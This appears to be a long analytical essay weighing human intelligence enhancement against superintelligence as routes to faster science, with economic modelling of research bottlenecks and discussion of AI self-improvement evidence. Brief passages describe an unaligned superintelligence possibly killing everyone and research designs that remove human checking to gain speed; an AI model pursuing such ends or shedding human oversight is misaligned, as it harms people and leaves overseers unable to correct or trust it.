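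Nobody has done iterated embryo selection in humans. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* identifies making sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells as the main obstacle. The sperm and eggs must carry the right chemical marks on their DNA, which control which genes are active as the embryo develops. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) calls getting these marks right the main bottleneck for all the strong genetic methods.

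Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement full-time, argues that a gain of about 50 IQ points is possible. Existing genetic scores explain more than 12 percent of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is at least one third. Raising a genome's score by 10 standard deviations should then raise intelligence by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the relationship stays linear far outside the observed range, and no person has ever had a score 10 standard deviations above average. Breeders have greatly changed some animal and plant traits through selection, so the idea isn't absurd, but nobody knows whether a brain that developed from such a genome would work well.

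### Editing genes

Gene editing tools such as CRISPR find a chosen DNA sequence and alter it, so they aren't limited to the variants the parents carry. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos in which he had edited one gene, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV. Doctors have since begun to treat a few inherited diseases, including sickle cell disease, by editing patients' cells.

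Intelligence is a much harder target because each variant contributes so little that an embryo would need hundreds of edits, each of which risks damage elsewhere in the genome. Editing, unlike selection, also requires knowing which variants affect intelligence. A polygenic score can use a marker that has no effect itself but tends to be inherited along with a variant that does, but editing that marker would achieve nothing. Gwern therefore thinks the method doesn't yet extend beyond a few edits per embryo.

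A bolder proposal is to edit the brain cells of adults. Benson-Tilsen optimistically puts the maximum gain at 2 to 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. The gain would be smaller than in an embryo because many of the relevant genes act during development and have since shut down, and because the editor would reach only some of the cells. *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, written by an advocate of editing, describes progress as slow but reports several new ways to make editing more efficient. Editing adult brains requires efficient methods, but having them wouldn't show that changing these genes in a mature brain makes anyone more intelligent.

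### Implants and drugs

Brain–computer interfaces record signals from neurons through electrodes, and some also send signals back. Most evidence in humans is about restoring lost abilities. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists implants that relieve Parkinson's disease, let paralyzed patients communicate, or control robot arms. Bostrom thought interfaces were unlikely to lead to superintelligence because surgery is risky and healthy people can already take in information faster than they can make sense of it. The eye sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, so a faster internet connection would do little to help someone stuck on a proof.

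Benson-Tilsen agrees that linking a brain to a computer offers little, because nobody knows what the computer should compute for it. Linking distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, seems more promising to Benson-Tilsen, since neurons can learn to use new connections to other neurons. But present implants have fewer than ten thousand connections, a large effect would probably need more than a million, and current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. In a reply, a reader who had spent several years researching enhancement objected that human trials have only put implants in brain areas that have little to do with intelligence. If so, the trials provide little evidence about the possible benefits or harms of implants elsewhere in the brain.

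Drugs would be the quickest route if they worked. Stimulants can keep a tired person alert, but the evidence that they improve reasoning in healthy, rested people is weak and inconsistent. The gains advocates consider possible are also small. In *SRG 4*, Gwern "would not be surprised" if creatine, a common food supplement, added 3 IQ points in ordinary people. Benson-Tilsen dismisses drugs as a way of producing great scientists. According to *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, the hard part with modest methods is having good reason to think they raise general intelligence rather than performance on one test.

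One reason to doubt that a pill could make people much more intelligent is that natural selection would probably have already produced any simple chemical change that did so without drawbacks. Benson-Tilsen calls this argument Algernon's law and points out several ways around it. For example, a change may have a drawback that no longer matters, such as needing more food, and embryo selection can apply much stronger pressure than natural selection did.

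Preventing harm to developing brains has a better record than any of these drugs. Iodized salt prevents a deficiency that lowers children's IQ by several points, and reducing exposure to lead prevents a similar loss. These measures help more people reach their potential, including some who will become scientists, but they don't raise the upper limit of human intelligence.

### Waiting for children to grow up

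If a couple chose an embryo in early 2027, the child would turn 25 in late 2052, about the age when many scientists finish their doctorates. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* puts the delay at 20 to 25 years, while Benson-Tilsen puts it at 15 to 20 because a few mathematicians do important work very young. Iterated selection would need years of laboratory research before the first such child was conceived. If research productivity declined at the rate seen in chip research, it would fall to about a sixth of its present level in 25 years.

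Bostrom added up the time needed to gather genetic data, persuade parents and raise children, and expected no significant effect from biological enhancement before the middle of the century, though he considered it clearly feasible. Iterated selection might give a whole population the ability of the most intelligent people in history, or somewhat more, which he called a weak form of superintelligence. He thought machines had vastly greater potential and would probably get there first. Enhanced scientists would also speed up AI research, which could bring machine superintelligence sooner.

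Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, because they could act on people who are already scientists. In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), Benson-Tilsen doubts that they would arrive sooner. Geneticists can learn which variants matter from the billions of people already alive, but nobody has comparable data on brain implants or edited neurons. Each trial on a volunteer might take months or years to show an effect, and animals are a poor guide to human reasoning. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects a strong adult method to take decades, unless a government funds it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Somebody might find a shortcut, but no adult method has yet made healthy people substantially more intelligent.

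Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" as a protection against AI if human-level AI arrives within 15 years, as many forecasters expect. The counterargument is that even a small chance of a longer wait makes the work worthwhile. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that a lethal AI appears, and that enhanced people could permanently remove the danger. The chance of surviving 40 years is 0.95^40, or about 13 percent, and the chance of surviving 50 is about 8 percent. If enhanced people had a solution ready in 40 years instead of 50, the total risk would therefore fall by about 5 percentage points. With a yearly risk of 10 percent, it would fall by only about 1 point. Both figures depend on the enhanced people succeeding, which is the least certain part of the argument.

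### Do higher scores become discoveries?

Raising people's intelligence would speed up science only if it led to more discoveries. Robertson and colleagues, cited in *SRG 4*, found that even among students in the top 1 percent of mathematical ability, differences in test scores predicted differences in later career outcomes, including doctorates, patents and scientific publications. This finding counts against the popular idea that extra intelligence stops mattering beyond some threshold.

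An older study seems to point the other way, though the evidence is weak. In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs. None of them won a Nobel Prize, while William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom Terman's team had tested and left out, both won the prize in physics. But Nobel Prizes are so rare that one would expect few or no winners in a group that size, and a single childhood test will miss some able people.

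Neither study shows the effect of deliberately raising a person's intelligence. Comparisons between siblings come closer, because differences in their genes are largely a matter of chance. The company behind the embryo score didn't measure scientific output, but it found that a sibling whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.15 standard deviations more education and a similar advantage in occupational status. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by about 1.1 standard deviations, so it should add about 0.17 standard deviations of education.

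A small rise in average IQ can matter for science because it can greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If the average rose by 7.3 points and the spread stayed the same, about 1 in 170 would, more than four times as many. Gwern doubts that IVF will ever account for more than about 10 percent of American births. If a tenth of parents used selection and got the full gain, the number of people above 145 in that generation would rise by about a third. If research output rose in proportion, that would offset about four years of decline in research productivity at the rate seen in chip research. With a gain of 1.5 points, which is more realistic given the losses in IVF, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about 4 percent.

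Advocates of strong enhancement want a few people who can solve problems that nobody alive can solve, rather than a third more people of a familiar kind. Studies of existing scientists can't show how much such people would discover. They would also need more than high intelligence. Benson-Tilsen expects wisdom, creativity, persistence and curiosity to be harder to increase than IQ, and hopes that with enough enhanced people, some will have these qualities by chance. A participant in *SRG 4* observes that even someone far more intelligent than John von Neumann would lack the time to become an expert in every field. Such a person would still face Jones's burden of knowledge, although they would learn faster.

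### Safety and fairness

Ordinary embryo selection is the safest of the genetic methods, because it picks a child the parents might have had anyway and alters no DNA. The main worry is that variants which raise intelligence may also have unwanted effects. The company checked its score against 20 psychological traits in American children and found mostly favorable associations, with no sign of more autistic traits. But it compared children from different families, so it could have missed effects that show up only between siblings.

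*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reports that, in a large British dataset, genetic variants associated with higher IQ in the people who carry them tend to be associated with lower IQ in their children who don't inherit them. The correlation between the two effects is −0.59. The essay treats this as a sign that researchers don't yet understand what polygenic scores measure, but doesn't conclude that genes really work in opposite directions in parents and children. The concern is modest for parents choosing among five embryos but serious for anyone planning ten rounds of selection.

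Access is unequal in two ways. UC Davis cites a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that parents, many of them from the technology elite, pay up to $50,000 for tests that include predicted IQ. Subsidies could deal with the price, but the scores would still work best for people of European ancestry, who supply most of the data. In the American sample, the company's score kept about 66 percent of its strength among African Americans and 59 percent among East Asian Americans, though the second group was small. Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that enhancement should be open to everyone once the expensive early stage is over, and that restricting it to people judged to be good would be impractical and ethically fraught. Open access wouldn't resolve the objection that a child can't consent to being selected or edited, which doesn't apply to an adult who volunteers for an implant.

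### Enhancing people before building superintelligence

Some of the people most worried about superintelligence want to enhance humans first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the argument in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think aligning a superintelligence (making sure it pursues the goals people intend) is possible in principle but beyond today's researchers. They compare those researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to making gold and couldn't reliably tell that they weren't. Most sciences correct such errors by trial and failure, but the first failure with a superintelligence might kill everyone.

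They hope that people a step or two smarter than Einstein or von Neumann could notice their own rationalizations and know when they really had a solution. They argue that an AI able to solve the problem would itself be dangerous and that people couldn't check its answer, whereas enhanced humans would share everyone else's emotions and basic motives. The doubtful assumption is that greater intelligence would bring good judgment. Benson-Tilsen, who supports the plan, accepts that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but thinks this gets harder as they understand the danger more concretely.

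A second argument, from *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* in the same supplement, is that many more very intelligent people would speed up research in many fields and so weaken the case for taking risks with superhuman AI. Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, imagines millions of geniuses already curing cancer and aging. This would remove a public justification for superintelligence, but companies that want money or power would still have a motive to build it.

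The obvious objection is that some of the people made more intelligent would build AI. *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that extra intelligence helps most where progress depends on difficult ideas, as in fundamental AI research. Regulation depends more on patient explanation and negotiation, so enhancement might speed up AI research more than it speeds up regulation. Benson-Tilsen, who wrote the paper, still supports enhancement and replies elsewhere with a "reversal test". Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one. But someone who fears AI research above all could believe that lower intelligence would reduce the risk, because a less intelligent humanity might take much longer to build a superintelligence, or never manage it.

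Yudkowsky and Soares say that governments must first stop the development of superintelligence, rather than rely on enhancement to win a race. They say the enhanced researchers would then need years or decades to work, and that the plan's success is very uncertain.

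## Why might superintelligence advance science faster than people with tools?

A superintelligence might advance science faster than people with tools because it could think faster, run as many copies, have better ideas and speed up the research that improves AI itself. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats the first three as separate forms, which he calls speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Good's argument for an intelligence "explosion" is based on the fourth, self-improvement. Speed and copying follow fairly directly from how computers work, but people who direct AI agents can share much of that gain. Self-improvement could bring the largest gains, though the best estimate from 2026 suggests that it isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

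### A country of geniuses

The best-known version of the case is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published in October 2024. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses" in a data center, made up of millions of copies of a model more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicts that such AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

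This is a tenfold speed-up, which is modest for a system of millions of minds, each working at least ten times as fast as a person. Amodei kept the figure low because experiments take time, data are scarce and regulators have to approve new treatments. According to *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, an essay critical of his view, Amodei said in February 2026 that he was 90 percent confident of seeing such a system within ten years. He split the remaining 10 percent evenly between outside disruption, such as a geopolitical crisis, and the possibility that skill at tasks with checkable answers won't carry over to tasks without them.

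### Speed, and the person in the loop

Bostrom imagines a mind that runs 10,000 times faster than a human brain and could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A scientist who used such a machine would get much less than a 10,000-fold speedup, because the machine would spend most of its time waiting for the scientist.

Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for computers with many processors, gives the size of the loss:

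overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

The steps that people keep for themselves limit how much AI tools can speed up a project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and a person spends 20 of them on steps such as choosing the question and judging the results. If AI does the rest ten times faster, the other 80 days become 8, and the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI does the rest instantly, the project still takes 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed five times.

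| Share of time taken by human steps | AI does the rest 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20 percent | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5 percent | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Someone who must spend 20 days on each project can finish only five in 100 days, even if they run several at once. Finishing more would require more colleagues or less human time per project.

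AI can shorten the human steps by summarizing results, pointing out the doubtful ones and drafting the next plan, which weakens the argument for removing people altogether. Cutting the human share of the time from 20 to 5 percent raises the maximum speedup from fivefold to twentyfold. But people can also shorten their steps by checking a smaller share of the work, as reviewers did at the software company that He and colleagues studied, and they then give up some of the control that defines augmentation.

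Amdahl's law applies to a superintelligence too, with experiments and clinical trials as the slow steps. Amodei's tenfold speed-up is possible only if the steps that AI can't speed up take no more than about a tenth of a project's current time. However, the law assumes that the steps stay the same. A better thinker might choose an experiment that makes the next five unnecessary, and that gain comes from the quality of thought rather than its speed.

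### Copies

Raising and training a scientist takes about 25 years. A company that has trained one AI scientist can copy it in minutes and run as many copies as its chips allow. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million researcher-years of work every year. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018, so the copies would slightly more than double the workforce.

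The result depends heavily on what "ten times human speed" means. A researcher works perhaps 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If the copies are ten times as fast hour for hour and never stop, they supply about 44 million researcher-years, or five times the human total. At Amodei's upper figure of 100 times human speed, they supply 100 million even without the extra hours.

Doubling the number of researchers would less than double the rate of discovery, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Even if output did double, the gain would offset only about a decade of falling research productivity at the rate seen in chip research. The number of AI copies would therefore have to keep growing, and it could. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If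 the number of copies grew at that rate, one million would become 36 million in three years, which is faster than any university system can expand.

People with tools could use these copies too. Ten million researcher-years would give each of the world's researchers just over one extra full-time colleague, which one person can easily supervise. After three years of growth at the same rate, each researcher would have about 40, and nobody could read everything they produced. Copying therefore favors superintelligence over supervised agents only once there are many more copies than people can direct.

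A million copies of one model may also think more alike than a million scientists with separate educations. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who observed in 2025 that a language model asked ten times to reflect on a book chapter gives much the same answer each time. If a whole field overlooks an idea, the copies may all overlook it too. Giving each copy different material and a different task should help, but nobody knows how much.

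### Better ideas

The argument from quality is that some scientific problems may need thoughts that no human can have, so more people or faster tools wouldn't solve them. By analogy, no number of chimpanzees would discover the structure of DNA, however long they worked. This is the hardest of the arguments to test, since nobody can list the ideas that humans are unable to have.

Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* argues that AI's advantage may come from combining roughly human reasoning with a computer's speed and memory, and from its ability to be expert in every field at once. The essay suggests that AI might never be much better than people at judgment or at drawing patterns from sparse data, because people may already be close to the theoretical limit at both. It already calls AI with these advantages superintelligence, which is a looser use of the word than Good's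 or Bostrom's.

Breadth could still matter a great deal, because it would relieve the burden of knowledge that Jones described. A reader of the essay who had studied number theory gave the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles could prove it only because Gerhard Frey had noticed a connection to elliptic curves, a subject that had seemed unrelated. Specialists rarely notice such connections because each knows only a small part of mathematics. An AI with human-level judgment and knowledge of every field could look for connections among all of them.

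A person can also ask a broad AI tool whether another field has already solved a problem, as a physicist who commented on the essay does, so both routes can benefit from AI's breadth. The argument from quality clearly favors superintelligence only if AI's judgment also becomes much better than ours, because then people who overrule the AI will usually make the result worse.

### AI that improves AI

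Cunningham and colleagues show that an intelligence explosion may not follow once machines can design better machines, though I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would. Ideas for improving AI can get harder to find, as they have for chips, so although a better AI does more research, the next improvement also takes more. Progress speeds up without extra people or chips only if each gain in AI research ability yields at least a proportionate further gain.

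They express this as a product of three terms:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1

Efficiency means how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. It has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort (staff and computing combined). Each tripling of efficiency has therefore required a tripling of effort, which makes the return to research about 1. A tripling of efficiency also raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 7 points. To keep the process going, those 7 points must triple research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 percent.

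Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent per point, so when efficiency triples, AI almost doubles the research effort. Companies have to make up the difference by hiring people and buying chips.

The 9 percent figure comes from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and METR's trial with programmers showed how wrong such reports can be. The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. In July 2026, OpenAI said the share of its research computing spent on running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year without a matching rise in progress, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is above 15 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues think AI's effect on research effort has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will soon be strong enough to reach the threshold.

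Even if the process becomes self-sustaining, it could stall. AI researchers need computing power for experiments, which used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, a program that uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

Data may be another limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published designs and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. An AI that invented better designs would add to the smaller gain, although it might also help find and filter data.

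Some algorithmic improvements work well only in very large training runs, so part of what looks like progress from better ideas may come from more chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an intelligence explosion. He expects the effect to be small because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, before their training runs have grown much.

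A self-improving AI would speed up science in general only if its new abilities were broad, and this requirement may be the most important limit for other sciences. Improvements to a training program are easy to check, so AI might become extremely good at making them without becoming equally good at biology. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI research could then accelerate while the rest of the economy hardly changed.

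### A sharp bend in OpenAI's data

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published data that may show this process under way. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, tested on the company's own code. Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and pretraining loss measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen.

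Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed 13 of these models for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into units.

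Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

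The bend doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw thinks the simplest explanation is that OpenAI had trouble enlarging its training runs for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of human research all at once. Data from the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) fit this explanation for the start of the bend, since OpenAI's agents completed only 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in March. By October they completed 46 percent, so AI could have contributed more to the later progress.

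A broader measure of capability raises the same doubt. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the pace of improvement roughly doubled once for OpenAI's models, in 2024, and once for Anthropic's, in late 2025. If AI research assistants were the cause, it would be odd for OpenAI's speed-up to come before agents were much use. Each company's speed-up may instead have come from starting large-scale reinforcement learning, which they did at different times.

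### Testing research judgment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI's research ability more directly. It gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, in areas such as selecting pretraining data and adapting pretrained models. The models and experts designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. The 24 experts came from organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the study compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem.

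The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it would need about 10 chip-hours to reach a score that took an expert 23. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert, which also strengthens the copying argument.

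On TasteVal, the quality of models' final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The speed at which recent models reach good results has improved much faster, so TasteVal supports the argument from speed more than the argument from quality.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most either tuned a known method or combined several, and none introduced a component that was new to the research literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, which weakens this as evidence against AI. The models were worse than the best experts at one important task, telling a real improvement from chance variation.

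TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. Its problems also have quick, reliable scores and need only one chip, unlike most research at a leading AI company. A METR update from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

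As with Amdahl's law, much of the gain from automating AI research depends on removing people from the process. Jaffe and Sherburn applied their trend to the model of Cunningham and colleagues. If AI ran all the experiments and no research money went to people, AI progress would sustain itself for most of the plausible values of an uncertain parameter. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only for the upper half of those values, and for none of them once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending.

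### Can present methods get there?

Some sceptics doubt that companies can reach superintelligence by continuing to train models in the present way, partly because pretraining seemed to have stopped improving. That concern was reasonable, because OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz notes. But loss fell steeply in 2026, which is strong evidence that pretraining is still improving, as Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

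*A Second Industrial Enlightenment* raises the deeper objection that companies can train AI to write proofs and code because a computer can easily check the answers, but nobody has an easy way to check which explanation of a surprising result deserves to be pursued. When astronomers found that Mercury's orbit didn't match Newton's theory, many looked for a hidden planet. Einstein eventually explained the mismatch by the curvature of spacetime, and the essay argues that his choice depended on a preference, which came before the evidence, for simple, unified theories. It also cites Kosmos, a 2025 autonomous research system whose statements were accurate 85 percent of the time in data analysis but only 57.9 percent of the time in interpretation.

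Part of this evidence is out of date. The essay, written in the spring of 2026, reports that AI had stopped solving open mathematical problems on its own, but by November mathematicians working with AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Still, a proof is the kind of answer a computer can check, so this success doesn't refute the objection.

TasteVal provides a better test. In four of its problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to work out what counted as progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models lost more than half their efficiency, but the newer one was still more than nine times as efficient as the older one. Progress on checkable tasks therefore seems to carry over to messier ones, though this test had only four problems, and each still had a correct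 score that the models could not see.

### When the route might open

People with tools are already doing science, so how much more superintelligence could add depends partly on when it arrives. Forecasters disagree about the date, partly because they are predicting different things. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI would be a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can, which is well short of superintelligence.

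The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. On Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). His median date for full automation was 2040.

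Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, because it assumes that the recent trend will continue and that the kinds of judgment they didn't test will improve just as fast.

How much superintelligence would advance science by 2050 depends heavily on when it arrives. Suppose it makes science five times as fast, which is the limit if a fifth of research time goes to steps that can't be sped up. Suppose also that tools alone make science 30 percent faster from 2027, like the rise in software releases that Demirer and colleagues found. By 2050, tools alone would produce about 30 years' worth of progress at today's pace. With no gain from tools before superintelligence arrives, the total would be 103 years' worth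 if it arrives in 2030 and 63 if it arrives in 2040. The ten-year delay would lose 40 years' worth of progress, but even the later date gives about twice as much as tools alone, provided the fivefold speed-up is real and people can use the results. Children from embryos selected in 2027 would only just be starting their research careers by 2050.

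## How much can greater intelligence speed up research when other steps stay slow?

Greater intelligence speeds up research a great deal only if it improves most of the steps in a project. In a model by the economist Benjamin Jones, infinitely capable machines would only slightly more than double the pace of research if they did only the tasks that machines do now. Making every researcher twice as productive would raise the pace by about half. Much larger gains require both better laboratory equipment and AI that takes over most of the tasks that people do. These limits depend on how strongly the slow steps hold back the rest, and economists disagree about that.

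### Jones's model

In his essay about a country of geniuses, Amodei suggested that people should be asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much faster progress becomes when the intelligence applied to it rises and other inputs stay the same. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turned this into a quantity that one can calculate. He treats research as a large set of tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analyzing the data, and combines them like this:

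rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × [average of r^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ)

Z is the outcome researchers want to improve, such as crop yields or survival from a particular cancer. In each task, r is the amount of work done, and ζ is a constant. If φ is below zero, progress slows as Z rises.

The most important parameter is θ, which sets how strong the bottlenecks are by determining the kind of average taken across tasks. If θ is 1, it is the ordinary average, and fast progress on one task makes up for slow progress on another. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic average, which stays close to the lowest values. Suppose that half the tasks proceed at a rate of 1 and AI does the other half infinitely fast. The ordinary average is infinite, but the harmonic average is only 2. Jones said that "bottlenecks kill infinities" in a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development*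 (2026), and compared research to a rocket with a thousand parts, which won't fly without its engine however good the other parts are.

Machines do some of the tasks and people do the rest. "Machines" here means AI, but also microscopes, centrifuges, particle accelerators and the buildings that house them. A research team has a fixed budget and divides it between people and machines in whatever way gives the fastest progress. The result is Jones's equation (8):

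growth rate of Z = ζ × Z^(φ−1) × D / [γ × (μ/M)^b + (1 − γ) × (w/H)^b]^(1/b)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D | The research budget |
| γ | The automation share, or fraction of research tasks that machines do |
| M | Average productivity of machines at the tasks they do |
| H | Productivity of people |
| μ | Price of machine time |
| w | Researchers' wage |
| b | θ/(θ − 1), which is 1/2 when θ is −1 |

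A unit of work costs μ/M from a machine and w/H from a person. When either cost falls, the same budget buys faster progress.

Jones then asks what happens if machines become λ times as productive and people keep only a fraction ρ of the tasks they do now. He writes the answer in terms of s, the share of research spending that goes to machines:

speed-up = [λ^(−b) × s × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ × (1 − s)]^(−1/b)

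His main examples set θ at −1, s at one third and γ at one half. The figure for s comes from American and OECD statistics, in which labor takes about two thirds of research spending. The figure for γ is an illustration. With these numbers, the formula simplifies to

speed-up = [(2 − ρ)/(3√λ) + 2ρ/3]^(−2)

### Smarter machines at the same tasks

Suppose machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, while people keep doing all of theirs. Then ρ is 1, the term with λ disappears, and the speed-up is (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25.

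The same answer follows from two steps. People's tasks made up two thirds of the work, so when the rest takes no time, the project goes 1.5 times as fast. Amdahl's law includes only this speedup. The team also no longer has to pay for the machines' work, so it can spend that third of its budget on people, which gives it 1.5 times as much labor and a total speedup of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Jones's model predicts a larger speedup than Amdahl's law because it assumes that money can speed up the slow steps. If a step takes five years however much the team spends on it, the second factor of 1.5 doesn't apply.

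Most of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold improvement in machine productivity. Machines twice as productive would raise the pace of research by 23 percent, machines ten times as productive by 68 percent, and machines a hundred times as productive by 104 percent. Going from a hundredfold improvement to an infinite one would add only another 21 percentage points.

AI can do only some of the tasks that machines do in research, because it can't replace equipment such as telescopes. If AI does half the machine tasks and becomes infinitely good at them, while the other equipment stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44.

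Jones finds that the marginal return to machine intelligence equals s, the share of spending that goes to machines. If s is about a third, making machines 1 percent more productive speeds up research by about a third of a percent. Laboratories can estimate this return from their spending, although much of that third goes to buildings and materials. The return shrinks as machines improve, because the team spends a smaller share of its budget on them. After a hundredfold improvement, machines would take only about 5 percent of the budget in this example, and another 1 percent increase in productivity would speed up research by about 0.05 percent.

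### Taking over people's tasks

The ceiling rises much faster when AI takes over tasks that people do now. With infinitely capable machines, it is 2.25/ρ², where ρ is the share of people's current tasks that they still do. If AI takes over a quarter of those tasks, ρ is 0.75 and the ceiling is 4. If it takes over 90 percent, ρ is 0.1 and the ceiling is 225.

Those figures assume that all machines become infinitely productive, including the instruments and buildings. Jones warns that other equipment would make such multiples even harder to reach, but doesn't calculate how much harder. In his formulas, if half the machine tasks stay as they are now, they add 1/6 to the sum inside the brackets, and the ceiling falls from 225 to about 18.

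| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Ceiling if all machines improve | Ceiling if half the machine tasks don't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25 percent | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50 percent | 9 | 4 |
| 90 percent | 225 | 18 |
| All | No limit | 36 |

Automation alone achieves much less. If machines took over every task without improving, the pace would rise by a factor of 2.25, and only because machines in this example cost about a quarter as much per task as people. If they cost the same, there would be no gain.

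Jones uses these results to ask when AI would become "transformative", which he defines as making progress ten times as fast. At θ = −1, AI would have to take over about half of people's research tasks to make this possible, however capable it was. The machines would have to become about 100 times as productive if AI took over 60 percent of people's tasks, but only about ten times as productive if it took over 80 percent. Even millions of genius-level AIs would therefore fall short of a tenfold speed-up if more than half of research had to happen outside a computer. If half the machine tasks didn't improve, AI would have to take over about 78 percent of people's tasks for a tenfold speed-up.

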